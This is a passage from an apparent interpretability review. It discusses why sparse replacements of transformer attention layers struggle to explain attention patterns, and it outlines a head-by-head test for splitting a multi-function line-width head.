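Most of the replacements also don't explain why heads attend where they do. Autoencoders and multi-token transcoders take attention patterns as given. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild the patterns from rank-one query-key features, but couldn't match them well with a reasonable number of features. The units from He and colleagues did much worse when their queries and keys had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads, or when the layer had fewer independent sets of query and key weights than it had heads. Attention patterns may therefore be harder to break into simple parts than the vectors heads write. Bushnaq and colleagues' query-key pairs are the most promising exception, but they come from one small model.

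For the first layers, it seems reasonable to calculate head by head without assuming that each head has only one function. A researcher can compute what a head writes for each possible source, sort the results by attention target, and add up the writes of heads that attend to the same tokens. Luger and colleagues propose a stricter test for the line-width head, which is to find weights for three new heads, each with one of the original head's functions, and check whether their outputs add up to the original output. Each new head would probably need an attention sink with almost no output, so that it adds little when only another head's function is needed.
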